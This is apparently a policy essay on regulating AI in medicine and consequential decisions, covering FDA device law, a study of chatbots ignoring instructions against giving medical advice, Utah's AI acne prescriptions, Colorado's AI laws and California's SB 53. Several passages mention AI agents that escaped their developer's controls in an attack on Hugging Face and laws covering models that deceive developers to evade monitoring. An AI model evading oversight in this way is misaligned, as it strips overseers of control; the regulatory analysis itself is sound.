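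One reason to treat the products differently is that someone who buys a rash app relies on its maker's promise that it can recognise rashes, and a regulator can check that promise. Nobody has made such a promise about the assistant, but people may rely on it anyway. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review from October 2026, observes that general models come with statements against clinical use while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions.

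The FDA can clear a narrow product built on a language model as a medical device. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* reports that the agency cleared UpDoc's software for managing type 2 diabetes on 23 December 2025, 85 days after the company applied. UpDoc describes it as the first cleared software in which patients interact directly with a large language model. Because the software was for a single disease, the FDA could ask for evidence about that disease.

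### Can instructions keep a model from giving medical advice?

A company that wants to stay outside device law could instruct its model not to behave like a device. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether this works with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, in versions from May and October 2024.

At the start of each conversation, the model was instructed to act as a support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation. It was told to give only information that supported a health professional, and not to replace or direct the professional's judgement. Naming a specific treatment would break these instructions, especially in an emergency. The FDA's guidance treats emergency advice as a device function because a doctor under time pressure can't check the reasoning behind it.

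The model then received three requests:

1. a question about preventive care for an imaginary patient
2. a question about an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose
3. a plea for help from a user who claimed to be "just an intern" and at a loss.

Weissman and his colleagues ran each of the five scenarios five times per model. They then repeated the runs with a longer instruction that included 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance. The table shows the share of responses that contained device-like advice.

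| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, final response | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, with either instruction | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short instruction | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, long instruction | 68% | 76% |

The 48 examples did not change the overall rate in emergencies. The plea was also mostly unnecessary, since GPT-4 had already given device-like advice every time without it. Even on preventive care, Llama-3 first broke the rules in one of five family medicine conversations and three of five psychiatry conversations, then replaced its text with a refusal.

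Each percentage is based on only 25 responses, so the 52% for Llama-3 means 13 of 25. Treating those responses as independent gives a range of about 31% to 72% for the true rate, but each question appears five times, so the real uncertainty is larger. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones follow instructions better but know more medicine, and it isn't obvious which would matter more.

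Weissman and colleagues' claim that all the suggestions were clinically appropriate is hard to accept, because their own table of examples lists "give aspirin" among Llama-3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. GPT-4's advice in the same table is much better and includes giving naloxone, the standard antidote, for an opioid overdose.

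It is also debatable whether breaking the rules was a failure. A person standing next to someone who has overdosed is better off being told about naloxone than being refused an answer. Bystanders already give naloxone and perform CPR, yet software that tells them to do so would meet the FDA's criteria for a device. Weissman and his colleagues point out that there is no regulatory category for software meant for bystanders.

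These results don't make GPT-4 a medical device, because the law depends on what a model's makers intend and the study measured what the models produced, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The study did show that a company can't assume an instruction will keep its product from giving the kind of answers a regulated device would give. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, a university summary, adds that such tools would probably meet the criteria for regulation if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

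### The FDA's 2026 guidance and consumer chatbots

Congress excluded some medical software from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA revised its reading of that exclusion on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Software for clinical decision support has to meet four conditions to qualify:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
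2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

The main change is that the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Under the agency's 2022 guidance, only software that offered a list of options could qualify for exclusion from those rules. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) recounts critics' complaints that this forced developers to invent alternatives even when clinical guidelines recommended one treatment. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026)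 notes that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate." The FDA can also withdraw this enforcement policy more easily than Congress can repeal an exclusion.

On the same day, the FDA relaxed its policy on general wellness products. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency won't focus on products that measure things like blood pressure or blood glucose. This helps a company that sells a wristband for fitness, but not one that sells the same wristband for diagnosing high blood pressure.

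The decision-support exclusion covers only software for health professionals, and the FDA has previously treated decision support for patients as a device. The wellness policy covers advice on sleep or exercise, but not the diagnosis of a lump. Whether a consumer health chatbot is regulated as a medical device therefore still depends on its intended use.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health that same month. It uses people's uploaded health records to help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and think about diet or exercise. OpenAI's announcement describes it as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), an opinion piece by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that the FDA should ignore this disclaimer. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask its ordinary chatbot about their health. Martin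 and Peile reason that if it builds a health product without safeguards against self-diagnosis, their absence is part of the design and therefore evidence of intent.

Martin and Peile's point about known use is good, and the 2021 rule clearly allows the FDA to consider it as evidence. The uploaded records also help their case, because explaining one person's blood test is closer to diagnosis than publishing an article about blood tests. But their argument from missing safeguards goes too far. A medical encyclopaedia has no safeguard against self-diagnosis either, and that doesn't mean its publisher intends to diagnose anyone. Martin and Peile also think the FDA should be required to act, while the rule only sets out what evidence the agency may use. They write that, in practice, the FDA leaves health chatbots unregulated.

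Another option is to classify a chatbot by what it does in conversation. *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* (Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, 2025) argues that device law should cover language models that act like therapists, citing documented harms, including suicides. This would stop a company from avoiding regulation by calling its therapy chatbot a "companion". It would be harder to apply to a general assistant, which might help with a tax return in one conversation and a panic attack in the next. The regulator would have to decide how much therapy-like conversation is enough to bring the assistant under device law.

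### Approving changes before they happen

Once a product is a device, the FDA takes a "total product lifecycle" approach, looking at how the maker designs and tests the device before sale and how the device performs and changes afterwards. Traditionally, the maker had to apply again before making a significant change. That works for a hip implant, but it is slow for software that its maker wants to retrain every few months.

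A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker carry out the changes described in the plan without a separate authorisation for each, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews both. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a maker can use such a plan on any of the FDA's three main routes to market, from comparison with an existing device to full approval.

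In a plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will build, test and release each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider specified in advance.

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, the FDA clears the rash app for telling adults whether a photo shows eczema, psoriasis or neither. The cleared version recognises 90% of eczema cases. The app's plan lets the maker retrain the model on new phone photos of adults, provided the new version still recognises at least 90% of eczema cases in a fixed set of test photos. Its result for any group of skin tones must also be no more than three percentage points below the cleared version's.

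In March, the maker adds 30,000 photos. The app now recognises 93% of eczema cases, and the results improve for every group. The maker records the tests, tells users about the update and releases it without asking the FDA.

In June, another round of training raises the overall figure to 94%, but the figure for people with the darkest skin drops to 84%, from 89% in the cleared version. The plan allows this kind of change, but the result fails the second condition, so the maker can't release it under the plan.

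In September, the maker wants the app to warn people about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model is already good at this, and the update would only add a line of text to the screen. But the update is outside the plan, because the FDA cleared the app for two other diseases and has seen no evidence on melanoma, so the maker has to file a new submission.

Comparing every version with the cleared one prevents small losses from adding up unchecked. If the plan instead compared each version with the previous one, a group could lose three points in each of four updates, 12 in total, without breaking the rule.

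### Why open-ended uses are hard to plan for

Testing the rash app takes work, but the amount is manageable. To estimate a success rate of about 90% to within two percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the maker needs roughly this many cases:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865

Two diseases and three groups of skin tones make six combinations, for a total of about 5,200 photos. The maker can reuse the photos for every update, as long as it keeps them out of the training data.

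A general health chatbot might face questions about 1,000 conditions. If people want four kinds of help with each, such as a diagnosis or advice on a drug, there are 4,000 combinations. Testing each combination on 865 cases would mean grading about 3.5 million answers per update. A doctor who graded one a minute would need almost 29 years of full-time work. A language model could do most of the grading, but somebody would have to check its grades.

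The maker could instead draw 865 questions at random from real conversations, which would measure the overall success rate well enough. But if 1% of the questions are about emergencies, the sample would contain about nine of them, and the chatbot could get most of those wrong without lowering the average much. Pooling similar conditions would help only if success with one condition predicts success with another.

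The intended use is also hard to define. If the maker defines it narrowly, the chatbot will keep answering questions outside it, as the tests by Weissman and his colleagues suggest. If the maker defines it as "answering health questions", almost any change fits the definition, so the plan limits little. A company that rents its model from a developer such as OpenAI also may not know what the next version will change, though it can keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it.

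Under European device law, the same difficulty arises at an earlier stage. Manufacturers begin their risk management by identifying the risks of a defined medical purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* examines manufacturers that adapt a general-purpose model to one medical task. It concludes that the model's remaining general abilities conflict with this established method, even though the finished product is specialised.

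Weissman and colleagues consider two options. Regulators could authorise software for "generalized" decision support, without listing specific diseases, or they could authorise the company and let it release products without a separate review of each. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the best way to judge the safety of software with such broad uses, and that approving a company may not ensure that its products work. They would also like technical methods for keeping a flexible model within its approved use, because instructions alone don't do this.

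### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a more modest approach, in which the software does one small task and doctors supervise it less as it proves reliable. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne.

In a Utah pilot of AI-issued prescriptions, adult patients pay from $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The pilot excludes severe acne and drugs taken by mouth. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system can choose only from treatments that the company approved in advance. This short list makes the system much easier to test than one that can write anything.

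Nolla's own description, as ABC News quotes it, has three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | None given |

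Other accounts differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, so it would end at about the 600th.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement between the system and physicians, and no serious adverse events. Because the stages have minimum lengths, the third can't begin before 28 December. These conditions are trigger points with specific values, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves the values to each provider. Nolla also sends the state monthly reports on the number of patients and any outcomes it has observed.

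The targets aren't very demanding, however. Nolla says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the launch, so it only has to avoid getting worse. Agreement is also a lenient measure, because a physician may approve a reasonable prescription even if they would have chosen another.

The rule on adverse events would reveal little about a system's safety, because serious harm from acne creams is rare. Suppose a good system caused such harm in 1 of 10,000 patients and a bad one in 5 of 10,000. Over 500 patients, the good system would have a 95% chance of causing no serious harm, and the bad one would have a 78% chance.

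Mistakes can more easily go unnoticed in the third stage. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1 in 200 was wrong in a way the patient didn't notice, a monthly sample of 100 would include such a mistake only about 39% of the time. The physicians would probably find one over several months. That delay seems tolerable for mild acne, but much less so for a heart drug.

The legal basis is a regulatory mitigation agreement, a temporary contract that relaxes particular state rules for one company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the relief to the services in Nolla's proposal. All the parties, including the state's licensing division, must sign any amendment to the proposal. Nolla's chief medical adviser has talked about treating patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring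 birth control. Either change would require an amendment, much as the rash app would need a new submission for melanoma. Nolla also can't use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the system's output, so it can't rely on the kind of notice that general chatbots carry.

Doctors haven't always welcomed these experiments. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April about an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The state included board members in planning the acne pilot.

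The agreement can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA gave permission before the pilot began. Under the FDA's criteria, the system seems unlikely to qualify for the decision-support exclusion, because it analyses images of the patient's face and, from the second stage on, no professional sees its recommendation before the patient does.

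In November, Utah's AI office published a draft law that would sort medical AI by how much a clinician checks before anything happens to the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A directive system acts first but must follow an approved written protocol. An integrated autonomous system makes diagnoses, treatment decisions or prescriptions that no clinician meaningfully reviews first. Under the draft, checking a sample of outputs or checking an output after it has reached the patient doesn't count as meaningful review.

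Nolla's system would be assistive for its first 100 patients, assuming the physicians have enough time and information to judge each case. After that, when it starts issuing prescriptions directly, it would become directive or autonomous, depending on whether its list of approved treatments counts as a written protocol. In either class, it could operate only under an agreement like the present one. Its legal class would change because a doctor no longer reviews each case first, even though the software and its intended use would stay the same.

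## Colorado and California: regulating decisions or regulating developers

Utah's draft law covers only medicine, but Colorado and California have broader AI laws. Colorado regulates the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, while California regulates companies that train very large models, whatever their customers use the models for. Colorado replaced its first law before the duties in it took effect, and California's governor vetoed a stricter bill a year before signing the current law.

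### Colorado's first law

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined an AI system as high-risk if, "when deployed", it makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether people get something, or on what terms, in one of eight areas: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. A system's output is a substantial factor if it helps make the decision and could change the outcome. A credit score that a loan officer reads before deciding would meet both conditions, even if the officer often disagrees with it.

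Because of the words "when deployed", classification would have depended on what the system was doing and not, as in the EU, on its intended purpose. If a recruiter asked an assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would have been high-risk in that use from the first request, without anyone having to work out whether the request changed its intended purpose. The drawback is that a developer (the American laws' term for roughly what the EU calls a provider) can't be sure when it sells a general product whether that product will be high-risk.

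The act eased this problem by limiting the developer's duty of care to risks from the "intended and contracted uses". The label therefore depended on how the system was actually used, while much of the developer's responsibility depended on the intended use. An employer that found a new use for an assistant would have borne most of the responsibility itself.

The act also listed general chat tools as exempt, alongside calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but this exemption had no effect. It covered tools that answer questions in ordinary language if their usage policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Tools that did neither were already outside the act's definition of a high-risk system.

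Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability. Deployers also had to:

- run a risk management programme and review it regularly over the system's life cycle
- assess the system's impact at least once a year, and within 90 days of a substantial modification
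- tell people about the system before the decision, and give reasons if it went against them
- let people correct their data and appeal, to a human if technically feasible
- report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general within 90 days.

Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments under certain conditions.

This was a lifecycle assessment tied to a use, much like the EU's rules for hiring tools. The act also required deployers to state how far their use had departed from the developer's intended uses, but only after somebody had modified the system. This information would be useful for a general assistant, but a deployer whose use had changed without any modification to the system didn't have to provide it.

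### Why Colorado replaced it

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 "with reservations". According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), he warned that the compliance regime was complex, that differing state laws could hamper innovation, and that lawmakers needed to refine the act before it took effect. Lawmakers tried and failed to amend it in 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They then postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025).

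The act didn't take effect on the new date either. In April 2026, xAI challenged it in federal court. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he wouldn't enforce the act that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

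The replacement drew largely on the work of a task force that the governor had convened to balance the interests of businesses and consumers, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first law "was pretty aggressive". His co-sponsor James Coleman called the new law "reasonable for businesses to comply with" in Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Their complaints are about the burden of the duties, not about regulating decisions, which the new act still does.

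### What the new act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the term "high-risk" and covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. These decisions fall in much the same areas as before, except that legal services are no longer included. To materially influence a decision, an output must be more than a minimal factor and affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

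This is a little narrower than the old test. Suppose a lender's tool gives a low score to an applicant with no income, whom the loan officer would have refused anyway. The 2024 act would have covered the score because it could have altered the outcome. Whether it did affect the outcome is open to argument. The attorney general can settle such cases by rule, and the draft rules of October 2026 contain a presumption about material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks the state to narrow that presumption to match the statute.

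The exemption for chat tools now has some effect. A tool that talks to consumers in ordinary language is exempt on two conditions:

1. Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision.
2. An acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such a decision.

The first condition refers to what "a person" intends, not what the developer intends. A lender that deliberately scores applicants with a chat assistant is presumably such a person and so can't rely on the exemption. The developer is protected separately, because it owes documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product for consequential decisions, or did something similar. A vendor that says nothing about hiring therefore probably owes its customer nothing in Colorado. This is nearly the reverse of paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines,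 under which that vendor's product is high-risk.

For a product made for such decisions, the procedure is fairly simple. Suppose a lender uses a scoring tool and turns down a Colorado resident on 1 March 2027. Before the decision, the lender must give notice that it uses the tool. By 31 March, it must explain in plain language what the decision was and what part the tool played. The applicant can ask to correct false data and have a human reconsider the case, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the tool and must look at the underlying evidence instead of defaulting to the score. Lenders already send notices under federal credit law, and the same notice can satisfy both laws if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

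Colorado has dropped the risk management programme, the impact assessments and the general duty of care. Developers must instead notify deployers of updates likely to affect the tool's results, and both must keep records for three years. If a new version of a lending tool starts rejecting more applicants from one neighbourhood, the lender should hear that there is a new version, but the act doesn't require anyone to test how it affects applicants.

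Discrimination law still gives companies a reason to test their tools. If a tool contributes to unlawful discrimination, a court can divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to pass its share to the other. The developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, advertised or otherwise provided for. The incentive to test depends on rejected applicants suspecting discrimination, which the new notices should make easier, and being able to prove it.

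Only the attorney general can enforce the act itself. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, unless it was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber of Commerce wants a binding delay of at least twelve months because the office could change that plan.

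### The veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to The Hill, and set a threshold for computing power. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters to check who their customers were.

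Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) asked whether the threshold for regulation should be based on the cost and computation behind a model or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought the bill was wrong to use cost and computation, for two main reasons.

His first objection was that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones, or more so, in which case the bill would give the public a false sense of security. His second was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions", he wrote, as long as a large system performed them.

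Newsom's objections imply that the bill covered too little, because small models can be dangerous, and also too much, because some uses of large models, such as drafting a letter, are harmless. These objections are compatible, since a test based on actual risk would add some small models and drop some uses of large ones. But he didn't say how a regulator would apply such a test to a model that can do thousands of things.

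In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't believe that the governor really considered the bill too narrow. He may be right about Newsom's motives, but that doesn't rebut Newsom's argument. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that voluntary commitments by AI companies are unenforceable and rarely work out well for the public. His reply is an argument against having no law at all, a position Newsom also explicitly rejected.

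A better answer to the point about basic functions is that SB 1047 would have regulated how developers prepared for the possible catastrophic use of a model, not its use for writing letters. Those precautions have to be in place before anyone knows how the model will be used. This answer works only for severe harms that are hard to undo. It would be a poor reason to make the developer of a large model check every letter for discrimination.

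Newsom's point that small models can be dangerous is sound, and the weaknesses of compute as a measure support it. But that is a reason to add dangerous small models to the law rather than to leave large ones out. He also complained that the bill couldn't adapt, but the Assembly committee had proposed letting a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

### What SB 53 requires

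After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after rejecting its predecessor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* had said the bill would be the first state law on catastrophic risk if Newsom signed it.

The law has two thresholds, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy:

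- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. This is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk.
- A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A company that only fine-tunes somebody else's model isn't a frontier developer unless it uses that much computing power itself.

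Catastrophic risk is defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property, and the definition excludes harm from information that was already public in much the same form.

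A lender could use a frontier model to unfairly deny loans to 100,000 people without creating a catastrophic risk under the definition. A criminal's use of a frontier model to direct a cyberattack step by step might also fall outside the definition, because a human would be supervising.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents, and what would lead it to update the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework is similar to the one in the EU's code of practice, which also lets the company pick its own thresholds.

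Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model, including its intended uses, before or at release. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The same requirements apply to a substantially modified version of an existing model.

The rules on internal use go further than the EU's AI Act because they apply before a model is on the market. A large developer must decide whether its safeguards are adequate before it uses a model extensively inside the company, and must plan for a model that evades the company's oversight. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

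Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Three of the four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's July attack on Hugging Face is not known to have caused any of these. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents in July escaped their controls, but OpenAI could argue that they did so by exploiting software flaws, not by deceiving anyone. The state might well get no mandatory report about one of the most serious escapes so far, though it can act in other ways, such as through its lawsuit against OpenAI.

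SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $3 billion in revenue, that is about 0.03% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $90 million. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation, which should make tips more likely.

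New York's RAISE Act, which AI Law Tracker lists as taking effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 in most respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that, unlike SB 53, it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them, and sets a higher maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations.

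### Did California answer Newsom's objection?

Like SB 1047, SB 53 selects developers by how much computation they used to train their models, regardless of how customers use those models, and focuses on catastrophes. Newsom's objection that SB 1047 applied stringent standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them would also apply to SB 53.

The duties changed much more. The law Newsom signed has no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, no new liability for harm and no checks on the customers of computing clusters. Lawmakers weakened it further late in the process. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also made some kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, according to another analysis, by the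 California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

So Newsom's objection to classifying by size seems to have depended on what the classification led to. This is defensible, because including a harmless model by mistake does little damage if its developer only has to publish documents, but a threshold that triggers liability or a forced shutdown has to be much more accurate.

SB 53's preamble accepts his other point, about small models. It says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the thresholds, but it can't change them itself.

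### Two products under both laws

Suppose a Colorado lender is considering two products. One is a general assistant whose developer trained its own model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earns $3 billion a year and forbids using the assistant in consequential decisions. The other is a small statistical model that a software firm sells to lenders to predict whether a borrower will repay. Both are also on sale in California.

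| Product and use | Colorado's 2024 act, if it had applied | Colorado's 2026 act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant drafts letters | Not high-risk | Not covered | Developer has all the duties of a large frontier developer |
| Assistant scores loan applicants | High-risk; most duties fall on the lender | Covered; the lender owes notices and human review, the developer probably nothing | Same duties as for drafting letters |
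| Lending tool scores loan applicants | High-risk; duties for developer and lender | Covered; the developer documents the tool, the lender owes notices and human review | Not covered |

Colorado's act treats the lending tool and the assistant almost alike when they do the same job, while California's SB 53 treats the assistant the same way whatever job it does. Each law also misses harms that the other addresses. The lending tool could discriminate against thousands of people without SB 53 applying to it, and Colorado's act would not cover an assistant that helped somebody make a biological weapon.

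The last column covers only SB 53. California has separate rules on automated decisions under its privacy law, which also start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They could apply to the lending tool in California if the privacy law covers the lender.

### Federal limits

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, on the ground that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on Congress and the courts. Colorado has since removed the part the order criticised.

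The xAI lawsuit is still a threat to Colorado's new act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that the suit could delay the act, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that it was still pending in October. By late November, Zweifel-Keegan nevertheless expected the act to start on time. No federal statute appears to have displaced either state's law. SB 53 yields wherever federal law overrides it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting system in place of California's.

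### Regulating the company

In 2025, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a third approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their rules would apply to the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than to particular models or uses. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research and development passed a certain amount.

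One argument for regulating companies rather than single models is that a threshold for training compute treats steps such as distillation and later training inconsistently. Rules based on use put duties on a great many ordinary businesses and still don't address the most dangerous capabilities. A company-wide rule would also spare start-ups.

Their other main reason is that much of the risk comes from how a company behaves. How well it guards its models against theft, what it lets them do internally and whether it listens to its safety staff affect every model it makes. Financial regulators supervise a large bank as a whole, in addition to the loans it sells, for a similar reason.

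The Hugging Face attack fits this argument well, because the failures were in OpenAI's monitoring and its handling of warnings. A regulator with authority over the company wouldn't have needed to decide whether the research model behind most of the agents was on the market.

SB 53 already regulates developers in part, since its framework, its rules on internal use and its whistleblower protections apply to companies. But it covers only companies that train a model above the compute threshold, and a company's revenue then determines how many duties it has. Revenue is an odd choice, because a start-up that raised $4 billion from investors and spent half of it on training would not be a large frontier developer if it had sold nothing. A test based on spending would include it.

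Newsom's objection also applies to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach of regulating companies. A small firm can download or distil a capable model and make something dangerous on a modest budget, and their approach would miss that firm until it grew. They can reply that new dangers will usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. That reply is reasonable for a new capability in a closed model, but it is weaker once the model's weights are public, because the developer can no longer control what happens to the model.

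A spending threshold can also cover the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on driverless cars without posing the kind of risk the rules address. Lawmakers could count only spending on general-purpose models, but they would then have to define such models, which is part of the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Companies might also divide their research among several firms, so the law would need a rule on affiliates like the one in SB 53.

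The proposal also wouldn't help the rejected loan applicant, because the lender and its software vendor are both too small to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan are addressing the risks of frontier development, so this is a limit of scope more than a flaw. A state that adopted their proposal would still need something like Colorado's law.

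## A proposal to grade risk by scenario

Most of the laws described so far fix their categories in advance, by a list of uses, a type of decision or an amount of computing power. In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) propose grading an AI system by the situation in which people use it, so the same system could be high-risk in one setting and minimal-risk in another. They keep the AI Act's four levels: unacceptable (banned), high (strict duties), limited (mostly transparency duties) and minimal (almost no duties).

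### Four components

The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. The panel explains the risk of a disaster by three components, and later climate research added a fourth. In the case of a flood, they are:

- Hazard, the source of possible harm, such as heavy rain.
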